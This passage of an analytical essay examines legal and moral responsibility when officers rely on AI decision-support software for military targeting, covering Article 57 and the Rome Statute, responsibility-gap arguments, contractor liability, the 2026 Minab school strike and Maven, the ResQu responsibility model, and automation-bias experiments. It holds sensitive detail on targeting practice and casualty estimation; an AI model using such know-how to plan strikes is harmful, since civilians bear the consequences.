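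Decision support largely avoids this problem, because the officer already has a particular building to ask about and, in a planned attack, may have a day or more to do so. An officer with that much time can hardly argue that checking would have destroyed the military advantage. Sari's argument also concerns who may do the work, and leaves the legal duty with the people who plan or decide on an attack. A draft text from United Nations talks in June 2026 similarly provides that responsibility cannot pass to machines.

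### When a wrong estimate is a crime

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a higher threshold. A person commits the crime by intentionally launching an attack "in the knowledge" that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in Article 57, and both make a conviction harder. The Statute lists this crime only for international armed conflicts.

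The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges apply the Statute, adds that the accused must have made the value judgement about excessive harm, based on the information available at the time. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

Suppose displaced families have moved into the four-storey building, and an accurate forecast would have been 120 deaths instead of six. The officer has seen only the forecast of six, sincerely believes it and approves the strike. Killing 120 civilians to destroy this command post might well be clearly excessive, but the officer did not know the attack would kill that many. The crime requires knowledge, so it is not enough that the person who launches the attack was careless and should have known.

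Now suppose that another team in the same headquarters had video from that morning of families carrying mattresses into the building. Nobody passed it on, though a simple check would have found it. The armed forces did not do everything feasible to verify the target or take all feasible precautions to limit the harm, so the state has breached Article 57. The team with the video did not know about the strike, and the officer did not know about the families, so neither has committed the crime. The state is still responsible for the breach because both worked for it, and state responsibility does not generally require that any official had a guilty mind.

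A wrong estimate does not always put the state in breach, because Article 57 requires effort rather than a particular result. If the families had arrived unseen an hour before the strike, and no feasible check would have revealed them, the strike might have been neither a crime nor a breach, even with 120 people dead.

At the other extreme, an officer who had watched the video and approved the strike anyway could not rely on the figure of six as a defence. The case is harder when an officer suspects that the figure is wrong and chooses not to look. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Galić* that recklessness could make an attack on civilians "wilful". The Rome Statute's wording appears stricter, so the result might depend on which court heard the case.

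An attack can violate the law of armed conflict without being treated as a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command's investigation concluded that some personnel had violated the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because they did not know they were firing on a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary action, and none faced criminal charges.

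### The responsibility gap and the nearest human

Some philosophers think that advanced machines will make such cases much more common. In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people deserve blame for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that keeps learning after delivery may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

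Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in "Killer Robots" (2007). Sparrow holds that in a just war someone must be responsible for the deaths, and considers who that might be when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose the target, and the programmers may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

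The argument is weaker for decision support, because an officer does choose the target. But the officer may base that choice on a label and a number they could not check. Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland argues that people deserve moral blame only if they understood the situation, could have intervened and were free to decide. Someone who was poorly informed is blameless unless the ignorance was their own doing. By that standard, if superiors gave an officer 20 seconds and no access to the underlying video, the officer may deserve little blame for choosing the target.

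Madeleine Clare Elish expects that officer to be blamed anyway. Her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones" compares operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, so it misled the operators when the valve stuck open.

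Elish's prediction that someone will be blamed can be true even if there is a responsibility gap. Matthias and Sparrow are asking who deserves blame, and an institution that can find no clearly guilty person may still blame the most visible one. The Rome Statute's threshold would protect the officer from a war crimes conviction, but not from a reprimand, a ruined career or public anger, all of which require much less proof.

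One reply to the gap argument is that existing law already assigns every duty. Assaad and Dorsey take this view of states and commanders, who they say cannot outsource their obligations to technology. This seems right about duties, since the invented case has a duty-holder at every stage after the purchase. But a duty can be breached without anyone being guilty of a crime, as when the mattress video led to a breach by the state.

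That result also predates machine learning, because large organisations have always been able to divide knowledge among people who do not talk to each other. Software can make this worse by adding stages between the person who sees the families and the person who approves the strike, and by making it harder to establish what either of them knew.

Miller responds by modelling human control on command responsibility. Commanders have never controlled every shot, but they answer for how they organise and supervise their forces. Miller would therefore require commanders to understand an autonomous weapon's abilities and limits, and to be able to restrict at least where and when it operates and investigate why it did something unexpected. For the casualty program, commanders might need to know that it leaves out pedestrians, bar its use in towns full of displaced people until staff have updated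 the figures, and be able to trace a bad forecast to its cause.

Command responsibility is a good model for supervision, but it does not fully solve the problem of guilt. Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be convicted for failing to control subordinates who commit crimes, even if the commander did not know about the crimes but should have. A program is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the officer who trusted it is innocent, there is no crime for which the commander can be held responsible. The supervisory duties in Article 87 of Additional Protocol I are broader because they also cover breaches that are not crimes, but the same armed forces usually decide whether to discipline a commander who neglects them.

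Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford to argue that the military organisation itself should bear moral responsibility. Crawford observes that armies tend to blame disproportionate civilian harm on a few bad individuals, when much of it follows predictably from the armies' own rules of engagement and standard procedures. Some philosophers reply that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt. A state can owe compensation under international law whether or not that objection is correct.

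### What developers owe

The company that wrote the casualty program has few direct duties under the law of armed conflict. Article 36 binds the state that acquires the program, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals, not companies. An engineer could in theory be an accomplice to a war crime, but the usual basis for accomplice liability under the Rome Statute requires that the person helped for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Selling software that turns out to be inaccurate would not meet that requirement.

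Most of a developer's duties therefore come from its contract. Assaad and Dorsey want states to make suppliers demonstrate legal compliance before any purchase. A ministry could, for example, require the company to report how often its headcounts are wrong and to warn of conditions in which they fail. But the families of people killed in the building are not parties to the contract, so enforcing those terms would fall to the ministry, which might prefer not to publicise the failure.

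The families could try to sue for negligence or a defective product. In the United States, however, the government is immune from claims that arise from wartime combat, and a separate defence can protect its suppliers. That defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned because his helicopter's escape hatch opened outwards. The government had required that design. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about.

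A lower court later gave suppliers even broader protection. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a warship equipped with the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the victims' families sued the United States over the crew's conduct and several companies over alleged defects in Aegis. The Ninth Circuit rejected both sets of claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because they arose from combat.

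The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) has made that kind of blanket protection harder to defend. A Taliban operative employed by a subcontractor built a bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomb severely injured a soldier, who sued the main contractor, Fluor, for negligent supervision. A lower court blocked the claim because of its connection to combat. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that a contractor is not protected for conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. *Hencely* concerned services at a base, so it does not settle liability for defective targeting software, but its reasoning would be hard to reconcile with a rule that protects every supplier whose product is used in combat.

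Much would then depend on who chose the feature that failed. If the army specified the population table that produced the figure of six, and the company followed the specification and warned that the table was out of date, *Boyle* would probably protect the company. If the army asked only for a forecast within one minute and left the method to the company, the case would look more like an example from *Boyle*, repeated by the U.S. Supreme Court, in which the government orders an air conditioner with a certain cooling capacity but does not say how to build it. The manufacturer in that example can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature. A company would generally get no protection either for a stock product that it sells to the army in the same form as to everyone else.

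Even without immunity, a lawsuit over the building would be difficult. The company would argue that the officer's decision, rather than its forecast, caused the deaths. That defence would make the officer Elish's crumple zone. The families would need evidence about the program and the strike that the military would probably classify. The three dissenting judges in *Hencely* warned that such trials could expose sensitive documents and put commanders' wartime decisions before a jury. That concern would be stronger in a case about targeting software than in one about a contractor's employee.

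The families may still receive money through a settlement between states. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranian victims of Flight 655, as part of a settlement with Iran and without admitting legal liability. The companies that built Aegis were not part of the agreement.

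## When a commander may rely on a computed output, and the Minab school strike

The officer who approved the strike on the four-storey building relied on a label and a number that software had produced. Officers in any headquarters routinely rely on other people's work, and the law of armed conflict does not forbid it. The legal difficulty begins when an officer relies on something that a reasonable commander in the same position would have questioned.

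### The reasonable commander standard

The standard grew largely out of case law. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary, given the facts as they appeared at the time. Their reasoning protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but honesty alone is a weak test because a commander can sincerely hold a belief he formed carelessly.

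The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a stricter test in *Galić* (2003), the trial of a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo. The trial judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. One incident was the shelling of a football tournament in June 1993. Many soldiers were there, but the judges held that attacking a crowd of about 200 people, including numerous children, would clearly be excessive.

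*Galić* refers to a reasonable person. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor preferred a "reasonable military commander", because a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage differently. Ian Henderson and Kate Reece defend the commander standard in a 2018 article on proportionality. The commander standard gives officers some latitude in judging the military value of a bridge. It should also make their technical errors harder to excuse, since an experienced commander knows that intelligence goes out of date and equipment fails.

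The treaty's test for target verification is what was "feasible". Wolf (2025) explains in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that lawyers usually read this as what is practicable, given both humanitarian and military considerations. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as slower operations or missed targets. Wolf also argues that the duty covers every stage at which a mistake could endanger civilians. It therefore applies when a force chooses a classification method and decides which features will mark something as a target, long before an officer sees a proposal.

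A commander who deliberately stays badly informed is still held to the standard. The committee on the NATO bombing wrote, in a passage Wolf quotes, that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. Which information counts as available therefore depends partly on what the commander and their state did to make it available.

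### What reasonable reliance needs

Neither *Galić* nor Article 57 mentions software, but nobody can make reasonable use of a computed output without knowing how it might be wrong. The commander, or someone on the staff who can answer for the system, needs to know how often it is wrong in similar conditions, how old its data are and what it does not check. They also need to check the output against another source whenever feasible.

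A commander needs more than a single accuracy figure, because the same program's proposals can be mostly right in one place and mostly wrong in another. Suppose the building-finding program detects nine in ten command posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other buildings. In a military district with 10 command posts among 100 buildings, it flags nine real ones and about one false one, so roughly 90 per cent of its proposals are right. In a town with 10 command posts among 5,000 buildings, the same error rates produce nine correct flags and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its proposals are right.

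A system's accuracy also depends on conditions such as weather. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that the US Army's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Later versions may do much better. But a commander who had seen only test results from clear weather would have had little reason to trust the system in snow.

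A computed output looks new even when its data is old, so the age of the data is easy to miss. A program run this morning may use a classification entered ten years ago. A record that old may still give the correct location of a runway, but a count of the people in a building can be wrong within an hour. An officer therefore needs the date of the underlying observation as well as the date of the report.

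An officer who knows what the system does not check can better interpret a screen with no warnings. The absence of a warning may mean that the software checked for a problem and found none, or that it did not check at all. The casualty program in the invented case accepts the label "command post" without checking it, so the absence of a warning is no evidence that the label is correct.

An independent check has to use different evidence, so three officers who each read the same file have carried out only one check. An analyst who looks at fresh video might catch nine out of ten wrong labels, but one who only confirms that the label on the screen matches the label in the database will catch none, however carefully they work.

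There are reasons to ask all this of software even though commanders rarely know the error rate of their own intelligence officers. A commander can ask an analyst how sure they are, and a good analyst will volunteer a doubt. Human mistakes also tend to vary from one analyst to the next, while a program can repeat the same mistake across a thousand buildings. How much is feasible depends on the time available, so a force that chooses the day of its attack has much less excuse than one under fire.

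### The strike on Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Counts vary and none is final. Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

Much of what is publicly known about the planning comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which draws on interviews with officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Their account is detailed but hard to check, because they spoke anonymously and the Pentagon has not published the investigation. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

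The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the record. The site's change of use was visible in satellite images. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of images in which a wall separating the school from the base first appears between 2013 and 2016. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

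At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system elsewhere in the government that had no connection to the main military intelligence database, which planners use for targeting. The old classification therefore remained in place for seven more years.

In early 2026 the classification entered the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning and targeting. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing target lists, and officials said Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

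Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, and the one at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the Los Angeles Times reports that commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. It is uncertain whether a review would have caught the error. The team might have noticed a playground while mapping the civilians around the base, or it might have started from the database and accepted the same label as everyone else.

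The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that a program decided to bomb the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Such an error can also happen without artificial intelligence. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The embassy had moved three years earlier, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have its new location.

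In the Belgrade case, the committee on the NATO bombing thought that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. An officer who approved the Minab strike from a file with no obvious errors could make a similar argument. That argument would be much less convincing from the people who set the pace of the operation and decided who would review the targets.

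### Was a check feasible?

The planning for the Minab strike fell short of what reasonable reliance requires in the age of its data, in its understanding of what Maven did not check and in independent checking. The failure was clearest in independent checking, because the school was a fixed building, the United States chose the date of the attack, and ordinary commercial images showed that the site had changed.

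The best defence of the planners is the scale of the operation. A first strike against a country with missiles may have to hit many targets at once, because any left for the next day can fire back. The NATO bombing committee also warned against judging precautions that had worked in a very high percentage of cases by a single incident. If planners were right about 999 targets out of 1,000, their precautions were arguably good.

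But unless the data improves, the expected number of errors from outdated entries rises in proportion to the number of targets. If one database entry in 200 is badly out of date, a campaign against 20 targets will probably include no bad entries, while a campaign against 1,000 will include about five on average. A commander with more targets therefore has reason to check more, but Central Command had less time for each target and fewer people to do the checking.

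Checking the targets would probably have taken modest effort. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a recent image of each site with its database entry, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 31 analysts. Some sites would take longer, and overhead images would show little of underground bunkers, but staff could have started with the oldest entries and with buildings close to a town. Under Wolf's test, a day's work by a few dozen analysts is a small military burden compared with the lives in one school. If time ran out, planners could have removed any building they had not checked and struck the rest of the base.

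Human Rights Watch (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Amnesty International UK wrote more cautiously that US forces "may have relied on outdated intelligence" and failed in the duty to verify. Amnesty's version is the better statement of the law, since old data alone do not prove a breach. The case against the United States is strong because the evidence of the site's new use was years old, visible and partly in its own files.

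The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but Wolf thinks the duty to verify is probably also part of customary law. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. At Minab that presumption would have had little effect, because the database entry was the sort of information that removes it. A wrong entry that looks certain is more dangerous than a blank one, because a blank entry gives someone a reason to check.

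### A check that each side left to the other

Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale information and inconsistencies in the intelligence behind proposed targets, according to the officials. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

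Both positions can be sincere. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data that goes into Maven, but that users of such tools often develop a working understanding that differs from the contract. A planner who has watched the software combine satellite images, reports and maps could easily assume that it also compares them. The contract may assign that comparison to the government, but a planner with several minutes per list is unlikely to have read the contract.

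The result can be worse than having no software. Suppose staff checking by hand would catch eight out of ten stale entries. They receive a new system, believe it does this check, and stop doing it themselves. If the system does not do it either, the number caught falls from eight to zero, while everyone believes it has risen. Nobody has refused to do the check, and no alarm alerts staff that it is not being done.

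The same thing may have happened to the analyst's 2019 note on the government's side. Someone who logs a discrepancy can reasonably assume that the people who maintain the targeting database will see it, and those people can reasonably assume that analysts will tell them when something changes. Both assumptions were wrong because the two systems were not connected.

The legal duty stayed with the planners and the state. A mistaken belief about Maven might reduce a junior planner's blame, but it does not show that the United States did everything feasible. The United States could have corrected that belief by asking Palantir one question, or by running a rehearsal in which staff entered ten records they knew were out of date and counted how many the system flagged.

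Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automated check was technically possible, although it does not prove that the company could have delivered one by February. Staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already made such checks. That assumption is now partly true, and planners may trust the new functions just as completely, so commanders need to know how many stale entries the functions miss.

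### Why proportionality could not have saved the school

The Minab school strike was first a failure to verify the target. An attacker who thinks a building is a military facility expects few civilians inside, and so has almost no civilian harm to weigh when judging proportionality.

The American casualty formula shows the effect. Take a two-storey building with 10,000 square feet of floor, all of it within the weapon's radius, and a casualty factor of 1.0. If the database lists the building as a naval facility, the analyst enters no civilians for it:

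*10 × 0 × 1.0 = 0 casualties*

If the analyst knows that it is a school in lesson time, with perhaps 15 people per 1,000 square feet, the result is very different:

*10 × 15 × 1.0 = 150 casualties*

These figures are illustrative, and the Pentagon has not released its own estimate. But with an input of zero, a careful officer could weigh the harm conscientiously, consult a lawyer and approve the strike without making any further mistake. A stricter cut-off would not have helped, since an estimate of zero does not exceed any cut-off. A more humane view of how many civilian deaths a naval headquarters is worth would not have helped either.

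A correct entry would have stopped the attack on the school before any proportionality judgement, since a working school with no military use is not a military objective. Proportionality would still have mattered for the other buildings. Amnesty found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures in the adjacent compound. Planners who knew about the school would have had to count its pupils as people at risk from those strikes, and might have chosen smaller weapons or waited until the children had gone home.

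### The UN mission's findings and the American response

The United Nations Human Rights Council set up an independent fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's treatment of protesters. The mission's September 2026 report also covered the war. It accused the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports complex in Lamerd, but Central Command denies responsibility for that strike.

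The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the finding that the second munition struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. "Intended" here means that the missiles were aimed at the building, not that anyone set out to kill schoolchildren. The finding is therefore consistent with the officials' account, in which precise weapons hit the building that planners had wrongly listed.

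The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the mission's view that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". This finding of recklessness is the most contestable part, because the mission attributes the awareness to the United States as a whole, while a criminal court would have to show what a particular person knew. According to the officials' account, the clearest warning was in a system that the planners apparently did not see.

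The mission and the officials also differ on the intelligence behind the strike. According to the mission, the United States relied on information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and did not verify it adequately. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the site's classification was outdated and that it was one of many sites on a list of naval targets.

Both accounts could be true. A report that a commander was at "the Minab compound" would have seemed to confirm the old label, and planners who believed the label would have had less reason to doubt the report. But the two accounts involve different failures. Staff could have corrected an outdated classification by looking at the building again months earlier, whereas a report about one man's movements has to be checked close to the time of the strike. The commander's reported presence also changes the legal analysis,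 because a commander is a lawful target wherever he is, and attackers who knew that he was inside a school would have had to weigh his death against the deaths of the children. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

The mission had limited access. It interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis, but Gulf News' *Report finds US attacks on Iranian school, sports complex* notes that Washington did not respond to requests for information and meetings. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and it cannot bring criminal cases. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court needs to convict.

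The US government rejected the report without offering another explanation of the strike. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said that only the Iranian regime had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said "we do not give credibility to findings in this report" and pointed out that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council. Neither response, as Gulf News reported them, addressed the age of the targeting data.

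The Pentagon's own investigation would be the best evidence of which intelligence the planners used. A preliminary inquiry had found by March that the United States was probably responsible, and officials say the full report has been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* described plans to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing. The elections have passed with no sign of the report. The causes of the strike were still undisclosed on 22 November, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by *The Atlantic*. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services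 Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon would decide when it is complete.

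## How much the human changes the outcome

After the Minab strike, Admiral Brad Cooper said humans had kept the final authority over what to attack. An officer can hold that authority and still approve everything the software proposes. Measuring what the officer adds requires comparing the software's recommendations with the officer's decisions over many cases.

### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a formula for that comparison in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call the result the human's causal responsibility, meaning the person's share of influence over the outcome. It is separate from legal duty and blame.

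The formula relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If *Z* is the action and *p(z)* is the probability of each possible action, then:

*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)*

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an action that is certain has an entropy of 0. The ResQu score is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the automation's variables are known, divided by the total uncertainty about it:

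*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) ÷ H(Z)*

Here *Y₁* to *Yₘ* are the data the automation collected, *Yₐ* is its analysis and *Yₛ* is the action it selected. A score of 0 means the automation's variables completely determine the action taken, and a score of 1 means the action taken is unrelated to them. For software whose only output is one of two recommendations, *Y*, the formula simplifies to *H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)*.

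Suppose a system recommends "strike" for half of the buildings it assesses and "do not strike" for the other half. If a reviewer always agrees, anyone who knows the recommendation also knows the outcome, so the score is 0. Another reviewer reverses 5 per cent of the recommendations in each direction. Half of the buildings still get struck, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains after the recommendation is:

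*−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29*

This reviewer changed only 5 per cent of outcomes but scores 0.29, so the score does not equal the share of outcomes changed. A reviewer who changed 1 per cent would score 0.08, and one who changed 10 per cent would score 0.47.

### Influence and quality

The score does not depend on whether the reversals were right. Suppose the system is wrong about 5 per cent of buildings in each direction. A reviewer who reverses exactly those recommendations raises accuracy from 95 to 100 per cent. A reviewer who reverses each recommendation at random with a 5 per cent chance lowers it to 90.5 per cent, but both score 0.29. A reviewer who ignored the system and tossed a coin for each building would get the maximum score of 1.

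A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. An officer would score 0 either by never looking at any video or by studying fresh video of every building and finding the software right each time.

The score also depends on which cases an auditor includes. The reviewer who scored 0.29 approved 95 per cent of the strikes the system recommended. If the auditor looks only at recommended strikes, the recommendation is always "strike", so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the reviewer's decision, and the short formula gives a score of 1. An armed force could therefore report complete human influence by leaving out the buildings its software rejected.

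The full formula has a further problem with proportionality. An officer might approve a strike on a command post whenever the forecast is six deaths or fewer, and refuse every other strike. Each decision could be predicted from the label and the forecast, so the officer would score 0, despite having chosen the limit of acceptable harm, which is the part of the judgement that the law most clearly leaves to people. The model suits target verification better, because a building either is a command post or is not, and the officer may have separate evidence about it.

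### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer also used the model to predict how much influence an ideally rational user would have. The prediction depends mainly on sensitivity, or how well the person and the system can each tell a real target from something that resembles one. If the system's sensitivity is more than double the person's, the predicted score falls below 0.2, even though the person makes the final decision on every target. They therefore call simple demands for a human in the loop misleading.

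The model gives the same score to a weapon that waits for approval and to one that fires unless someone stops it, but only because it ignores time. If a distracted operator doesn't respond in time, the weapon that needs approval doesn't fire, while the other one does.

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the predictions on 60 students in Tel Aviv. The students played factory inspectors who judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed whether a classification system had labelled the item defective. The researchers controlled how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. A sensitivity of 1.0 corresponds to being right about 69 per cent of the time, and 2.3 to about 87 per cent.

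| Participant's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Ideal ResQu score | Measured ResQu score | Sensitivity together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 2.6 |

Weak participants paired with a strong system had almost four times as much influence as they should have. They overestimated their ability and would have done better by copying the system's light. When both were strong, the pair did better than either alone.

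The students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. Weak participants gave themselves 2.5 with the strong system and 4.3 with the weak one. Strong participants gave themselves 3.9 and 4.9 respectively. Average ratings followed measured influence closely, but they depended most on how good the participants thought the system was. An officer's own account of who made the decision is therefore useful evidence, although it may partly reflect the software's reputation.

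In a second experiment, 30 weak participants used two strong systems, one of which was so cautious that it wrongly flagged 65 per cent of good items. Participants relied on the cautious system much less, and their measured influence rose from 0.43 with the ordinary system to 0.85. Their decisions got worse, however, as the combined sensitivity of participant and system fell from 2.0 to 1.0, no better than participants achieved alone.

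### How often people follow wrong advice

Those students mostly trusted the system too little. Some researchers have found a great deal of the opposite mistake, automation bias, in which people trust a system too much.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 and 46 per cent correctly.

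These numbers compare wrong advice with right advice, so they do not show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, also cautions against applying them directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

A real system that is seldom wrong can do much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists read cases with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the model's mistake and so gave a wrong diagnosis instead of a correct one. That is about one in ten of the model's errors and 0.2 per cent of all observations.

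Experiments closer to targeting produced much worse results. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemies from civilians in simulated drone strikes. The two experiments had 558 participants, according to the Houston Herald. Participants made a choice, heard a robot's advice, which was random, and chose again. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time and their final choices about 50 per cent, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. The final choices were therefore no better than chance. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

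### Cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an algorithm. The advice was right or wrong at random, and some rounds had none.

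Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people who knew almost nothing about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a little more background, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the switching rate, like the ResQu score, measures influence, and it includes people who were right to change their minds.

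A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. In May 2025, it gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for other differences, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

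The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was still in testing, while the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two. This is encouraging for anyone who wants commanders to ask about a system's error rate, but it does not show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier. The cadets were also students, and they were not making these decisions in combat.

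Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials it is based on is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the participant's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

People can still die when humans distrust correct software output. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS *Vincennes* had correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress and shot the airliner down. A reviewer who overrules software that has found families in a building could make the same kind of mistake.

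### What changes the error rate

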